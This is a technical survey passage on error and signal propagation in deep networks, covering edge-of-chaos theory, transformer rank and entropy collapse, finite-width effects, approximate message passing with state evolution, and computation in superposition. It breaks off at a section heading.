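*On the Selection of Initialization and Activation Function for Deep Neural Networks* (2018) shows that on the edge of chaos, which for ReLU is at $\sigma_w^2 = 2$, correlations between inputs change as a power of depth instead of exponentially. Even there, ReLU networks lose the differences between inputs as depth goes to infinity. Over 50 layers at this setting, a relative error of 0.01 falls only to 0.0095, but one of 0.2 falls to 0.097. Schoenholz and colleagues had left ReLU out of their framework because its signal variance may never settle at a fixed value.

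In a tanh network the signal does settle, so absolute and relative errors grow together. With $\chi = 1.1$, the error energy grows a millionfold in about 145 layers and the relative error a thousandfold. These figures hold only while the error stays small. An FP32 rounding error of relative size $6\times10^{-8}$ would reach $6\times10^{-5}$, which is well within the range of the approximation. An FP16 rounding error of 0.0005 would reach about 0.5, where the slope at $c = 1$ is no longer accurate enough and the full recursion is needed. With $\chi = 0.9$, the depth scale is about 9.5 layers, and only 0.5% of the error energy remains after 50 layers.

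### Testing the depth scale

Gradients, which determine how training changes each weight, pass backwards through the same Jacobians, so their energy also changes by a factor of $\chi$ per layer. Schoenholz and colleagues tested this with MNIST images on random networks with 240 layers of 300 neurons. The gradients grew or shrank exponentially over many orders of magnitude, at close to the predicted rates.

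They then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. Training worked up to a depth of about $6\xi$, where the differences between inputs have shrunk by a factor of around 400. For $\chi = 0.9$, this depth is 57 layers. The paper doesn't explain the number 6, but the depth scale $\xi$ depends only on the weight and bias variances, and the same limit held for both datasets and for two training algorithms.

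The paper also treats dropout, a training technique that sets a random selection of neurons to zero on each run and so adds a new source error in every layer. Two runs on the same input differ because they drop different neurons. In a bias-free network that drops 1% of its neurons, a single layer lowers the correlation between the runs from 1 to 0.99, a relative error of 0.14. Later layers multiply this error by their gain and add new ones, until the correlation settles below 1. The edge of chaos and its infinite depth scale disappear. In the experiments, dropping 1% of the neurons limited training to about 100 layers.

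The same reasoning should apply to quantization noise, provided the noise in each layer is independent of everything before it. In the ordered phase, the accumulated error then levels off with depth. If each layer adds a noise-to-signal ratio of $Q$ and has a gain of 0.9, the total approaches $10\,Q$ as the network gets deeper.

### Residual connections and normalization

In a plain chain, every layer multiplies the error by roughly the same factor, so the growth is exponential unless $\chi$ is exactly 1. Labatie proves that in ReLU networks without residual connections, this repeated multiplication always causes the signal either to collapse to a point or a line or to be overwhelmed by noise. With residual connections and batch normalization (which standardizes each channel over a batch of inputs), the error grows as a power of depth, and neither problem occurs.

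The mechanism is easiest to see in a transformer that normalizes the hidden state before each part of a block. At initialization, the updates of different blocks point in unrelated directions, so their energies add, and the energy of the residual stream after $\ell$ blocks is roughly proportional to $\ell$. Normalization therefore shrinks an inherited error of a given length more in later blocks, and the energy it adds to the update error falls like $1/\ell$. The gain of block $\ell$ in absolute terms is $1 + \zeta/\ell$ for some constant $\zeta$, and the product of these gains over the first $\ell$ blocks grows like $\ell^{\zeta}$.

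Alekseev (2026), in *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers*, derives the exponent from the variances of the weights:

$$\zeta = \frac{\tfrac12\sigma_{\text{ff}}^2}{\tfrac12\sigma_{\text{ff}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{att}}^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{ff}}$ is the combined scale of the two feed-forward matrices, and $\sigma_{\text{att}}$ is the combined scale of attention's value and output matrices. Attention appears only in the denominator. The calculation assumes that random attention averages evenly over all tokens, so errors that are independent across tokens mostly cancel. The averages still add energy to the residual stream, which makes later blocks less sensitive.

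Since $\zeta$ is never above 1, the error energy grows no faster than the energy of the stream. At the standard initialization of the vision transformer that Alekseev used, $\zeta$ is about 2/3. Between blocks 10 and 100, the error energy grows 4.6-fold and the energy of the stream tenfold, so the relative error falls by about a third. The worst-case theorem for transformers allows an early error to grow exponentially in the square root of depth for a stream that grows at this rate, because it adds lengths where the average-case calculation adds energies.

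Some recent transformers replace normalization with $\tanh(\alpha h)$ or the similar $\mathrm{erf}(\alpha h)$, applied to each entry of the hidden state. This also keeps the input to each block bounded, but errors pass through it differently. Once the stream has grown, most entries lie on the flat parts of the curve, and only those near zero still respond to an error. Their share falls like $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, since the typical size of an entry grows like $\sqrt{\ell}$. The gain of block $\ell$ is then $1 + c/\sqrt{\ell}$ for some constant $c$, and the error energy grows like $e^{\sqrt{\ell/\lambda}}$, where $\lambda$ depends on the weight variances and $\alpha$. This growth is slower than exponential in depth but eventually faster than any power of depth.

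Alekseev tested both predictions on random vision transformers with 128 blocks, using 120 CIFAR-100 images. In the middle and deep blocks, the predicted size of the Jacobian was typically within a factor of 1.25 of the measured one. Agreement was worst when the attention weights were large. Real images violate the assumption that all pairs of input tokens are equally similar, but the differences between pairs shrank with depth.

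Training runs with the error function agreed qualitatively with the theory. These models failed to learn beyond a certain depth, and this limit was deeper for smaller $\alpha$. Models with normalization learned at about the same rate at all tested depths. Alekseev ran each setting only once, usually for 10 to 20 passes over the data, so the exact limits are uncertain.

### Attention as a random energy model

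Alekseev assumed even averaging, which holds only if the query and key weights are small. *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them* (Giorlandino and Goldt, 2025) calculates what happens for weights of any size. Its theory tracks the similarity between the tokens of one text, whereas Poole and colleagues tracked the similarity between two runs.

With random query and key weights, the attention scores of a token are Gaussian random numbers. Softmax exponentiates them and normalizes the results, which gives the same form as the random energy model that the physicist Bernard Derrida introduced around 1980. In that model, a physical system has a huge number of states with random Gaussian energies, and the probability of each state is proportional to an exponential of its energy. At high temperature the probability spreads over very many states, and below a critical temperature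 it concentrates on a few. In attention, the other tokens correspond to the states, the attention weights to their probabilities, and larger query and key weights to a lower temperature.

Suppose a text has $T$ tokens, normalized and initially unrelated to each other, and let the scores have standard deviation $\beta\sqrt{\ln T}$. The critical value of $\beta$ is then $\beta_c = \sqrt2$. The average of $e^{a}$ over a Gaussian score $a$ comes mostly from scores near $\beta^2\ln T$, while the largest of $T$ scores is typically about $\sqrt2\,\beta\ln T$. When $\beta$ is below $\sqrt2$, many tokens have scores near $\beta^2\ln T$, and the sum in softmax is close to its average. Above $\sqrt2$, the sample contains no such scores, and the few largest ones dominate the sum. For 1,024 tokens, the change occurs at a standard deviation of about 3.7.

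If the tokens have already become similar, the threshold is higher. For an average squared token length $q$ and an average inner product $p$ between tokens, both divided by the dimension, it is

$$\beta_c = \sqrt{\frac{2}{q(q-p)}}.$$

The sum $Y$ of the squared attention weights measures how concentrated attention is. In the limit of infinitely long texts it is zero below the threshold and $1-\beta_c/\beta$ above it. At twice the threshold $Y$ is 0.5, the same as if a token divided its attention equally between two others. One attention part without a residual connection changes the average cosine similarity $c$ between tokens to

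$$c' = \frac{c}{(1-c)\,Y + c}.$$

With $Y = 0$ this is 1 for any positive $c$. Every token receives the same average of the whole text, so all differences between tokens disappear after one step. Researchers call this rank collapse. Above the threshold the differences survive, but attention concentrates on a few tokens, which the random weights determine, and training becomes unstable. This second failure is called entropy collapse, after entropy, the usual measure of how spread out a distribution is.

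Residual connections slow down rank collapse but do not prevent entropy collapse, so Giorlandino and Goldt recommend small query and key weights together with strong residual connections. Their equations show how strong the residual connections have to be. Suppose a residual connection multiplies the hidden state by $\alpha$ before adding the update, and the value weights preserve the average length. If the network normalizes after adding the update, then below the threshold each attention part multiplies $c/(1-c)$ by $1 + 1/\alpha^2$. With $\alpha = 1$, ten attention parts raise a similarity of 0.1 to 0.99, even without the feed-forward parts. With $\alpha = 3$, they raise it only to 0.24. Normalizing before each part, as most current language models do, delays rank collapse considerably, because each update is then small compared with the hidden state.

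The main test fed short stories to a random 60-layer BERT-type transformer, in which every token can draw on the whole text. The measured similarity between tokens followed the predicted curves closely. Giorlandino and Goldt then trained models from two starting points in each of the three regimes. Those that started in rank or entropy collapse failed to learn. A simulation of a single attention layer with 1,024 tokens reproduced the change at $\beta_c$ only roughly. Texts of finite length start to deviate from the infinite-length limit at about half the threshold, which makes the transition gradual instead of sharp.

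The theory is less complete for language models that generate text. Each token in these models can draw only on earlier tokens, and the first few have hardly any to average over. The two numbers $q$ and $p$ therefore no longer describe all tokens, and the theory is an approximation for tokens late in the text. It also does not directly predict the effect of an error. One can infer that rank collapse removes errors that differ between tokens, along with the real differences, but an error shared by all tokens passes through an average unchanged.

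### Finite width

A layer with a finite number $n$ of neurons deviates from the averages by a relative amount of order $1/\sqrt{n}$, and these deviations accumulate with depth. *Finite-width shift of the edge of chaos in deep neural networks* (Caesar, 2026) describes the logarithm of the energy of a small error as a random walk. Each layer adds a random step with mean $\ln\chi + a/n$ and increases the variance of the sum by $b/n$. For tanh networks on the edge of chaos with $\sigma_b^2 = 0.05$, $a$ is $-1.68$ and $b$ is about 4.

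The constant $a$ is negative because each layer multiplies the error energy. If each layer multiplied it by 1.1 or 0.9 with equal probability, the average over many networks would not change. But a network with equal numbers of both factors would lose 1% of its error energy every two layers, since $1.1\times0.9 = 0.99$. A few networks with many factors of 1.1 keep the average up. In a tanh network of width 64, the typical error energy falls 14-fold over 100 layers although $\chi$ is exactly 1. Individual networks also differ so much that one standard deviation after 100 layers is a factor of 12 in either direction.

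This distinction appears to settle a disagreement between calculations of the average over networks, which had shown no shift in the edge of chaos to first order in $1/n$, and simulations of individual networks, which had shown one. In Caesar's analysis, a typical network needs a weight variance about $8/n$ higher than an infinitely wide network does to preserve small errors, while the variance that preserves the average error energy is slightly lower. At widths of 64 and 256, the simulated drift agreed with the formula to within 1% or 2% over most of the tested range.

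For random rotation matrices, which preserve the length of every vector, the shift was about a quarter as large as for Gaussian matrices, so most of the Gaussian shift comes from uneven stretching. The measured values here were 13% to 18% below the theoretical predictions, and Caesar has not found the reason.

The effect of finite width depends on the ratio of depth to width. A fully connected tanh network with 64 layers of 5,000 neurons, roughly the proportions of a large language model, would have a typical error energy 2% below the infinite-width prediction, with a spread between networks of about 25%. Finite width is therefore unlikely to be the main reason predictions fail for language models. Even in a network with 96 layers of 64 neurons, correcting the weight variance for finite width made no clear difference to training. Accuracy on MNIST was 90.3% with the correction and 89.3% without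 it, with a standard error of 1.2 percentage points for the difference.

Caesar also measured how well the size of an initial difference predicts the final one, by passing 128 pairs of inputs, some nearly identical and others very different, through the same tanh network. Where the network was close to linear, the predictable part of the variation in the output differences was about $1.2\,n/L$ times as large as the random part, for $n$ neurons per layer and $L$ layers. That ratio is 94 with 5,000 neurons per layer and 64 layers, but 0.8 with 64 neurons per layer and 96 layers.

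### Reused and trained weights

All these results assume that the weights are independent of the hidden states they multiply. A recurrent network violates this assumption even before training because it applies the same matrix at every step, so after the first step the hidden state depends on the matrix that multiplies it next. Seleznova (2026), in *How Long Does Infinite Width Last?*, calculated the consequences exactly for linear recurrences, which some recent alternatives to transformers use for long texts. The hidden state at step $t$ is $W^t x$, where $W$ has complex Gaussian entries with variance $1/n$.

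Infinite-width theory predicts that the average energy stays at 1. This is accurate as long as $t$ is much smaller than $\sqrt{n}$. When $t$ is comparable to $\sqrt{n}$, the average energy approaches

$$\frac{2n}{t^2}\,\sinh\!\left(\frac{t^2}{2n}\right).$$

In a recurrent network of width 4,096, the energy is 4% above the prediction after 64 steps, 1.8 times the prediction after 128, and about 10 times after 192. A feedforward network with new weights in every layer deviates noticeably only at a depth comparable to its width, here thousands of layers. Even then, its average energy stays stable and only the fluctuations grow. In Seleznova's simulations, recurrent ReLU networks amplified the signal faster than linear ones, while ReLU networks with new weights at each step kept its energy close to 1.

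In a linear network, an error obeys the same equation as the signal, so these figures also give the average growth of an error. If every step adds a new, independent error, the energies of these errors add up at first, but the total grows much faster from around $\sqrt{n}$ steps onward. These are averages over networks, and Caesar's distinction suggests that a typical network may amplify errors less. Approximate message passing is an algorithm that also reuses one random matrix, but a correction term makes its errors Gaussian again, so a one-number recursion called state evolution can predict them.

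Training makes the weights depend on the data as well. Gradient descent changes each matrix in response to the hidden states that enter it, so the terms in the sum over neurons are no longer unrelated. The hidden states of trained language models are also not Gaussian. Among 2,000 draws from a Gaussian, the largest is usually between 3 and 4 standard deviations from zero, whereas a single channel of a trained model can hold most of the hidden state's energy on certain tokens. Giorlandino and Goldt note that their assumption that tokens are equally similar to one another fails after the first update. Some researchers try to follow such changes with mean-field theories of training, and others measure the Jacobians of trained models directly.

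The layers of a trained network also depend on each other, because training adjusts them together. In a random residual network, a block's response to an inherited error is as likely to point along that error as against it. The cross term in the error recurrence therefore averages to zero, and each block adds to the absolute error energy on average. Chen and colleagues measured a counteraction in trained models that this theory does not predict, so the counteraction probably develops during training.

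## Approximate message passing and state evolution

Approximate message passing (AMP) comes from signal processing. Donoho, Maleki and Montanari introduced it in *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (2009). Compressed sensing means recovering a signal from fewer measurements than the signal has entries. State evolution can predict AMP's errors even though AMP reuses one random matrix.

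### The problem and the algorithm

The unknown signal $x_0$ has $N$ entries, most of them zero. We have $n$ measurements, each a weighted sum of the entries plus noise:

$$y = A x_0 + w.$$

We know the matrix $A$, whose entries are independent Gaussians with mean zero and variance $1/n$. The noise $w$ has variance $\sigma^2$ per entry. If $\delta = n/N$ is below 1, infinitely many signals fit the measurements even without noise, so a recovery method has to use the signal's sparsity.

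AMP starts from the estimate $x^0 = 0$ and repeats two lines:

$$z^t = y - A x^t + \frac{1}{\delta}\,\big\langle \eta'_{t-1}\big\rangle\, z^{t-1},$$

$$x^{t+1} = \eta_t\big(x^t + A^{\top} z^t\big).$$

The first line computes a residual, the difference between the measurements and those the current estimate would produce. Its last term is the correction, known as the Onsager term, which is zero in the first step. The second line multiplies the residual by the transpose of $A$, adds the result to the estimate and applies a function $\eta_t$ to each entry. The sum $x^t + A^{\top}z^t$ is a noisy copy of the signal, so $\eta_t$ acts as a denoiser. For sparse signals the usual choice is soft thresholding, which sets every entry between $-\theta$ and $\theta$ to zero and moves all others towards zero by $\theta$.

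The angle brackets denote the average slope of the denoiser over all entries. Soft thresholding has slope 1 at the entries it leaves nonzero and 0 at the rest, so the average is the fraction of entries left nonzero. With $\delta = 0.5$ and a fifth of the entries left nonzero, the Onsager term adds 0.4 times the previous residual.

Without this term, the two lines combine into

$$x^{t+1} = \eta_t\big((I - A^{\top}A)\,x^t + A^{\top}y\big),$$

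which is a network layer with the weight matrix $I - A^{\top}A$, the bias $A^{\top}y$ and the activation function $\eta_t$. Every step uses the same matrix, so the iterations form a network whose layers share their weights. Gregor and LeCun built such a network and trained its parameters. On one test problem, according to *Onsager-corrected deep learning for sparse linear inverse problems* (2016), the trained network needed 16 layers to bring the squared error down to about 0.03% of the signal energy, and AMP needed 25 iterations. Training made the network faster, but the theory that predicts AMP's error no longer applies to it.

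### Why the algorithm needs the Onsager term

Bayati and Montanari (2010), in *The dynamics of message passing on dense graphs*, first consider an imaginary version of the algorithm that draws a new matrix $A$ in every step, takes new measurements with it and leaves out the Onsager term. The input to the denoiser is then

$$x_0 + A^{\top}w + (I - A^{\top}A)(x^t - x_0).$$

The new matrix is independent of the current error $x^t - x_0$, and the entries of $I - A^{\top}A$ behave roughly like independent Gaussian numbers with variance $1/n$. If the error has mean square $m_t$ per entry, each entry of $(I - A^{\top}A)(x^t - x_0)$ is a sum of $N$ uncorrelated terms with total variance $N m_t/n = m_t/\delta$. The term $A^{\top}w$ adds variance $\sigma^2$. The denoiser therefore receives the true signal plus Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2 + m_t/\delta$. Random-network theory uses the same argument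 for layers with independent weights.

The real algorithm has only one matrix, and its estimate already depends on it. Take a single measurement $a$. In the previous step, its residual $z_a^{t-1}$ entered the estimate of entry $i$ with weight $A_{ai}$. Now the algorithm multiplies that estimate by $A_{ai}$ again:

$$A_{ai}\,\eta(\ldots + A_{ai}z_a^{t-1}) \approx A_{ai}\,\eta(\ldots) + A_{ai}^2\,\eta'(\ldots)\,z_a^{t-1}.$$

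The last term is the contribution of the measurement's own earlier residual. Each such term is small, since $A_{ai}^2$ is $1/n$ on average, but the squares are never negative, so the $N$ terms add up to about $\frac{1}{\delta}\langle\eta'\rangle z_a^{t-1}$. This sum does not shrink as the system grows. Computing $y - Ax^t$ subtracts it from the residual, and the Onsager term adds it back.

AMP approximates an older algorithm that takes more computation but avoids the echo altogether. For each entry, the older algorithm keeps a separate estimate for every measurement, computed without that measurement's own residual. With 10,000 entries and 5,000 measurements, it keeps 50 million estimates, while AMP needs only 10,000, plus the previous residual.

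Without the Onsager term, AMP becomes iterative soft thresholding, a standard method whose errors do not follow state evolution even for arbitrarily large systems. Bayati and Montanari cite numerical studies in which it behaved very differently from AMP.

### State evolution

With the Onsager term in place, the variance $\tau_t^2$ of the noise at the denoiser's input follows the same recursion as if every step had a new matrix:

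$$\tau_{t+1}^2 = \sigma^2 + \frac{1}{\delta}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(\eta_t(X + \tau_t Z) - X\big)^2\Big].$$

Here $X$ is a random entry of the signal and $Z$ is a standard Gaussian variable. The expectation is the mean squared error of the denoiser when its input has noise variance $\tau_t^2$. The next variance is this error divided by $\delta$, plus the variance of the measurement noise. The recursion starts at $\tau_0^2 = \sigma^2 + \mathbb{E}[X^2]/\delta$. The initial estimate is zero, so its mean squared error is $\mathbb{E}[X^2]$.

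Bayati and Montanari proved this for Gaussian matrices and any fixed number of steps, in the limit where $n$ and $N$ grow at a constant ratio. The denoiser must be Lipschitz continuous, and the signal and the noise must have enough finite moments. They also showed that the differences between the denoiser's input and the true signal have a Gaussian distribution in the limit, so one can predict other averages besides the variance, such as the share of entries that survive the threshold.

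The proof uses a technique that Erwin Bolthausen developed for spin glasses, which are models of disordered magnets. It tracks what the steps so far have revealed about $A$, rather than how the estimate depends on $A$. Each step reveals only the products of $A$ and its transpose with particular vectors. For a Gaussian matrix, the part of the matrix orthogonal to those vectors is still as random as a new draw. The next step therefore adds a new Gaussian part and some leftovers from earlier steps. The Onsager term cancels the only non-Gaussian leftover that does not vanish in a large system.

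### A worked example

Suppose the signal is Gaussian with energy 0.1 per entry, there are half as many measurements as unknowns, and the noise variance is 0.01. The best denoiser for a Gaussian signal is linear and multiplies its input by $0.1/(0.1+\tau_t^2)$, which leaves a mean squared error of $0.1\,\tau_t^2/(0.1+\tau_t^2)$.

The variance starts at $0.01 + 0.1/0.5 = 0.21$. At this noise level the denoiser's error is 0.0677, so the next variance is $0.01 + 0.0677/0.5 = 0.145$. The variance then falls to 0.129, then 0.122, and settles near 0.118. The final mean squared error of the estimate is $(0.118-0.01)\times0.5 = 0.054$, a little over half of the signal energy.

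Near the end of the run, the recursion shows how quickly a disturbance decays. If someone adds independent Gaussian noise of variance 0.01 to the denoiser's input in one step, the variance is 0.0042 too high in the next step and 0.0018 too high in the one after. We can calculate this gain of 0.42 per step without running the algorithm, and we would like to do the same for a trained network.

A sparse signal in which a tenth of the entries are 1 or −1 and the rest are zero has the same energy. The linear denoiser does no better on it, because its error depends only on the signal's energy. With soft thresholding at $\theta = 1.2\,\tau_t$, the variance falls from 0.21 to 0.130, 0.091 and 0.070 over the first three iterations and settles near 0.029. The final mean squared error is 0.0097, less than a fifth of the linear denoiser's.

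The linear denoiser must multiply every entry by the same factor, which is 0.46 at the end, so suppressing the noise on the empty entries also shrinks the real ones to less than half their size. Soft thresholding sets 77% of the empty entries to exactly zero and reduces the magnitude of the real ones by only 0.21.

This advantage extends beyond the numbers chosen here. Bayati and Montanari point to statistical work on estimating a single number from a noisy observation, showing that when the number is very rarely nonzero, soft thresholding with a suitable threshold has the smallest worst-case error of any method. In state evolution, the next variance depends on the denoiser only through its mean squared error, so a denoiser that is best for a single entry is also best for AMP as a whole. The advantage does depend on sparsity, since no denoiser beats the linear one for a dense Gaussian signal.

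### A small mean can make AMP diverge

So far the matrix entries have had mean zero. Caltagirone, Zdeborová and Krzakala (2014), in *On Convergence of Approximate Message Passing*, studied matrices with entries

$$\frac{\gamma}{N} + \frac{1}{\sqrt N}\,\mathcal{N}(0,1).$$

With 10,000 unknowns and $\gamma = 3$, the entries have mean 0.0003 and standard deviation 0.01. A mean this small is too small to notice from a few entries, but it can make AMP diverge.

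This happens because the mean acts on all entries in the same way. Let $D$ be the average error over the entries of the estimate. The mean adds a multiple of $D$ to every measurement, and multiplying by the transposed matrix then shifts every entry by $\gamma^2D$. State evolution must now track $D$ and the algorithm's own estimate of its error variance, as well as the true mean squared error.

If $D$ is exactly zero, it stays zero, and the equations predict the same success as for a matrix with mean zero. But this solution can be unstable. Each step multiplies a small $D$ by a negative factor, which is about $-0.1\,\gamma^2$ late in the run for nearly noise-free measurements and a signal with 10% nonzero entries. Above $\gamma = 3.16$ the factor's magnitude exceeds 1, so $D$ changes sign and grows with every step. In a finite system $D$ is never exactly zero and typically starts at around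 $1/\sqrt N$, so AMP never converges for such $\gamma$.

Between $\gamma = 2.20$ and $3.16$, $D$ grows only during part of the run, and very large systems should still converge. In experiments with 1,000 to 16,000 unknowns, however, AMP began to fail near $\gamma = 2.20$, so Caltagirone and colleagues recommend that value as the practical limit.

The simplest remedy is to subtract the mean from each column of the matrix and from the measurements. Damping, which changes the estimate only part of the way in each step, also helps, but only up to a point. Caltagirone and colleagues also tried the algorithm with separate estimates, which needs more computation, and updated one randomly chosen entry at a time. With 10,000 unknowns, this version converged quickly even for large means, though they caution that it won't converge for every matrix.

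### Independent entries that are not Gaussian

The exact distribution of the matrix entries matters much less than their mean. *On Universality of Non-Separable Approximate Message Passing Algorithms* (Lovig, Wang and Fan, 2025) summarizes earlier results on this property, called universality. If the denoiser acts on each coordinate of its input separately, predictions for Gaussian matrices also hold for matrices with other independent entries. Most proofs require distributions with thin tails. *Universality of approximate message passing under a fourth-moment tail condition* (2026) requires only a weaker condition on the tail of the fourth moment, for independent entries with mean zero and normalized variance. It also proves that the independence behind Bolthausen's technique holds in general only for Gaussian entries.

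Many useful denoisers combine entries. An image denoiser, for example, compares neighbouring pixels. Normalization and attention in a transformer also combine entries. State evolution can handle such functions when the matrix is Gaussian. Berthier, Montanari and Nguyen (2017) proved this in *State Evolution for Approximate Message Passing with Non-Separable Functions* for all Lipschitz continuous denoisers, under some technical conditions. They also reconstructed a 170 by 170 pixel photograph from half as many measurements as pixels, using a denoiser that averages similar patches of the image. The measured error closely followed state evolution's prediction.

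But universality can fail for these denoisers, as Lovig and colleagues show with a simple example. Their denoiser applies a function to each entry and then rotates the whole vector. The rotation puts the average of the entries, multiplied by the square root of their number, into a single coordinate. With 10,000 entries averaging 0.5, this coordinate is 50, while the others have ordinary sizes.

The next multiplication by $A$ adds 50 times one column of the matrix to the result. If the entries of $A$ are Gaussian with standard deviation 0.01, this contribution is Gaussian too. If they are all 0.01 or −0.01, it changes every entry of the result by exactly 0.5 or −0.5. The distribution of the result now depends on the distribution of the matrix entries, and the Gaussian prediction is wrong in the second case.

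Trained language models also have a few channels far larger than the rest, so this failure may well be relevant to them. Some denoisers that combine entries are unaffected. Lovig and colleagues prove universality for local filters, in which each output depends on a bounded number of inputs and each input affects a bounded number of outputs. They tested this on a 150 by 150 pixel image, using a Gaussian matrix and one whose entries had equal size and random signs. The errors with the two matrices were nearly identical and close to the prediction.

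### Correlated matrices

Real measurements are often correlated, but the algorithm can sometimes account for the correlation if it is known. Suppose $A = C_1 G\, C_2$, where $C_1$ and $C_2$ are known matrices that create correlations between rows and between columns, and $G$ has independent entries. A change of variables moves $C_1$ and $C_2$ into the functions applied between multiplications, leaving $G$ as the random matrix. The new functions combine entries, but the theorem of Berthier and colleagues still applies when $G$ is Gaussian. For other independent entries, Lovig and colleagues require the known linear maps to be sufficiently generic, which excludes special cases like their rotation. The method fails if the correlation is unknown or if removing it leaves entries that still depend on each other.

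Another approach makes no assumption about the strength of the correlations, only about their directions. Any matrix is a product of a rotation, a stretching along the axes by factors called singular values, and another rotation, where either rotation may include a reflection. The matrix is rotationally invariant if both rotations are uniformly random. The singular values can be anything, so the matrix may stretch some directions a thousand times more than others.

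Vector approximate message passing (VAMP) is a version of AMP for these matrices. It alternates between estimating the signal from the measurements and denoising that estimate using the signal's distribution. After each step, it subtracts the previous step's contribution from the result, which serves the same purpose as the Onsager term. VAMP has its own state evolution, which accounts for the matrix's singular values.

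Abbara, Baker and colleagues (2019), in *On the Universality of Noiseless Linear Estimation*, found that without noise the singular values do not affect whether the signal can be recovered. Undoing the first rotation and the stretching leaves some rows of a random rotation, whatever the singular values were. With noise, the error does depend on the singular values, because undoing a singular value of 0.1 multiplies the noise in that direction by 10.

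Abbara and colleagues also ran VAMP on matrices that are not rotationally invariant. They used matrices from the discrete cosine transform, matrices with entries of 1 and −1 in a fixed pattern, and the outputs of a neural network layer with random weights and random inputs. For all of them, recovery without noise succeeded or failed almost exactly where the theory for Gaussian matrices predicts. State evolution evidently works for more matrices than the proofs cover, but this test did not include trained networks.

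### Versions for several layers

AMP also exists for networks with many layers. Daniels, Gerbelot and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-layer State Evolution Under Random Convolutional Design*, start from a network whose output is

$$y = \varphi_1\big(W_1\,\varphi_2(W_2 \cdots \varphi_L(W_L x))\big).$$

Multi-layer AMP estimates a network's input and hidden states from its output, its weights and the distribution of its input. In each iteration, it updates its estimate for every layer by combining information passed back from the output with information passed forward from the input's distribution. Onsager terms correct for the repeated use of each weight matrix. State evolution predicts the mean squared error in every layer after every iteration.

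Multi-layer state evolution tracks this error, which measures uncertainty about hidden states and exists even if no layer makes an error. It therefore differs from the hidden error of a disturbed network. For example, an undisturbed ReLU network has zero hidden error at every layer. But someone who sees only that a ReLU output is zero can conclude only that the input was not positive. If the input was drawn from a standard Gaussian distribution, the best guess of its value is −0.80, with a mean squared error of 0.36.

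The original multi-layer version of approximate message passing makes the familiar assumption that the weights are independent and Gaussian. Daniels and colleagues extended it to random convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image, so each weight appears many times in the full matrix. They proved that the same state evolution holds, up to a rescaling, if the filter weights are independent and the number of channels is large. They did not include batch normalization, which many practical networks use.

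Xu, Hou and colleagues (2022), in *Approximate Message Passing for Multi-Layer Estimation in Rotationally Invariant Models*, allow the matrices to have any singular values, provided that different layers' matrices are independent and their rotations are uniformly random. The correction becomes more complicated, subtracting a weighted sum of earlier estimates with weights that depend on the singular values. In tests on a two-layer ReLU network with 3,000 inputs, the algorithm recovered the input about as well as multi-layer VAMP and ran between 30 and almost 200 times faster, because it does not have to decompose the matrices.

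In some cases state evolution describes a network that has learned from data, with the weights as the unknown signal. *Matrix inference and estimation in multi-layer models* (Pandit, Sahraee-Ardakan and colleagues, 2021) treats the training inputs as the known matrix and the first-layer weights of a two-layer network as the signal, with the second layer fixed and known. State evolution then predicts how well the learned network performs on new data. *High-dimensional learning of narrow neural networks* (Cui, 2024) reviews this line of research, which also covers small attention models and autoencoders. In this research, the input dimension and the number of training examples go to infinity together, while the number of hidden units stays fixed. Related recursions describe gradient descent itself. None of these results concern an error that passes through many trained layers.

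### What a trained network would have to satisfy

Most deep networks have different weights in each layer, so they do not have the correlations that the Onsager term corrects, which come from reusing the same matrix at every step. Their weights still depend on the hidden states, because training has fitted them to each other.

A single step of gradient descent shows how this happens. For one training example, it adds a multiple of $g\,h^{\top}$ to a weight matrix, where $h$ is the hidden state entering the layer and $g$ is the gradient at the layer's output. Suppose the layer has width $N$, the entries of $h$ are around 1, and the entries of the added matrix are around $1/N$. Random weights are around $1/\sqrt N$, so at a width of 10,000 the change is only about a hundredth of the original weights. But when the layer receives a similar hidden state, the $N$ changes that affect each output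 all act in the same direction and shift it by around 1, which is as much as the random weights contribute.

The nonzero mean that Caltagirone and colleagues studied has the same mathematical form, with a vector of ones in place of $g$ and $h$. They could still describe it by also tracking the average error, because there was only one special direction and they knew which it was. Training adds many such directions that nobody chooses in advance. A recursion would need at least one more number for each direction that matters, plus a rule for how the nonlinear functions mix them.

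Accounting for the singular values of the trained matrices would not solve this. Rotationally invariant theory allows any singular values but assumes random singular vectors, and gradient descent adjusts those vectors. Xu and colleagues also assume that the layers are independent, and that assumption fails too. Moving the correlations into the denoiser works only if someone has measured them and the rest of the weights behave like a random matrix.

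Even with suitable weights, state evolution would apply only if the error looked like Gaussian noise unrelated to the signal. AMP's correction ensures this in a large system. An ordinary transformer has no such correction. Because of counteraction, its total error also depends on the angles between errors, which a single variance does not describe.

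## Error accounts for hand-built networks with more features than neurons

In a hand-built network, researchers choose every weight themselves, so they know what each weight is for and what an ideal network would compute. This makes the error from superposition well defined. Researchers can use such networks to learn how interference between features spreads through the layers and what it takes to stop it, but not whether trained networks work the same way.

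### Storing features and computing with them

Suppose a layer of width $D$ stores $m$ features, with $m$ greater than $D$. Each feature $i$ has a direction $\phi_i$ of length 1, and the hidden state is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the feature's value $x_i$. To read a feature, take the inner product of the hidden state with its direction:

$$\phi_i\cdot h = x_i + \sum_{j\neq i} (\phi_i\cdot\phi_j)\,x_j.$$

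The sum on the right is the interference. For random directions, its inner products are around $1/\sqrt D$ in size, with random signs, so $k$ other active features of size 1 cause interference of about $\sqrt{k/D}$. In a layer of width 1,000, that is 0.05 for 3 active features and 0.32 for 100.

Inactive features add nothing to the interference sum, however many the layer stores. If few features are active at once, the number a layer can store with tolerable interference grows exponentially with its width.

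Computing with the features is harder, partly because a readable signal may not be enough for later layers to compute with. A linear classifier may separate the inputs that have a feature from those that don't, but only by a tiny margin. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, prove that two features can each be separable in this way while their logical AND is not, even after another layer of neurons. They therefore use a stricter condition, which requires the value read for each feature to stay within a small $\varepsilon$ of 0 or 1 on every input.

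Hänni and colleagues' basic example computes the AND of every pair of features. With one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would take 499,500 neurons. They instead connect each neuron to a random subset of the features and set its bias so that it fires only if at least two of them are active. Averaging the neurons that receive both features of a pair then gives an estimate of their AND. Other active features make some of these neurons fire wrongly, but on sparse inputs this affects only a small share of them. Up to logarithmic factors, the error is at most about $s^2/\sqrt D$, where $s$ is the largest number of features that can be active at once.

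### Removing errors between layers

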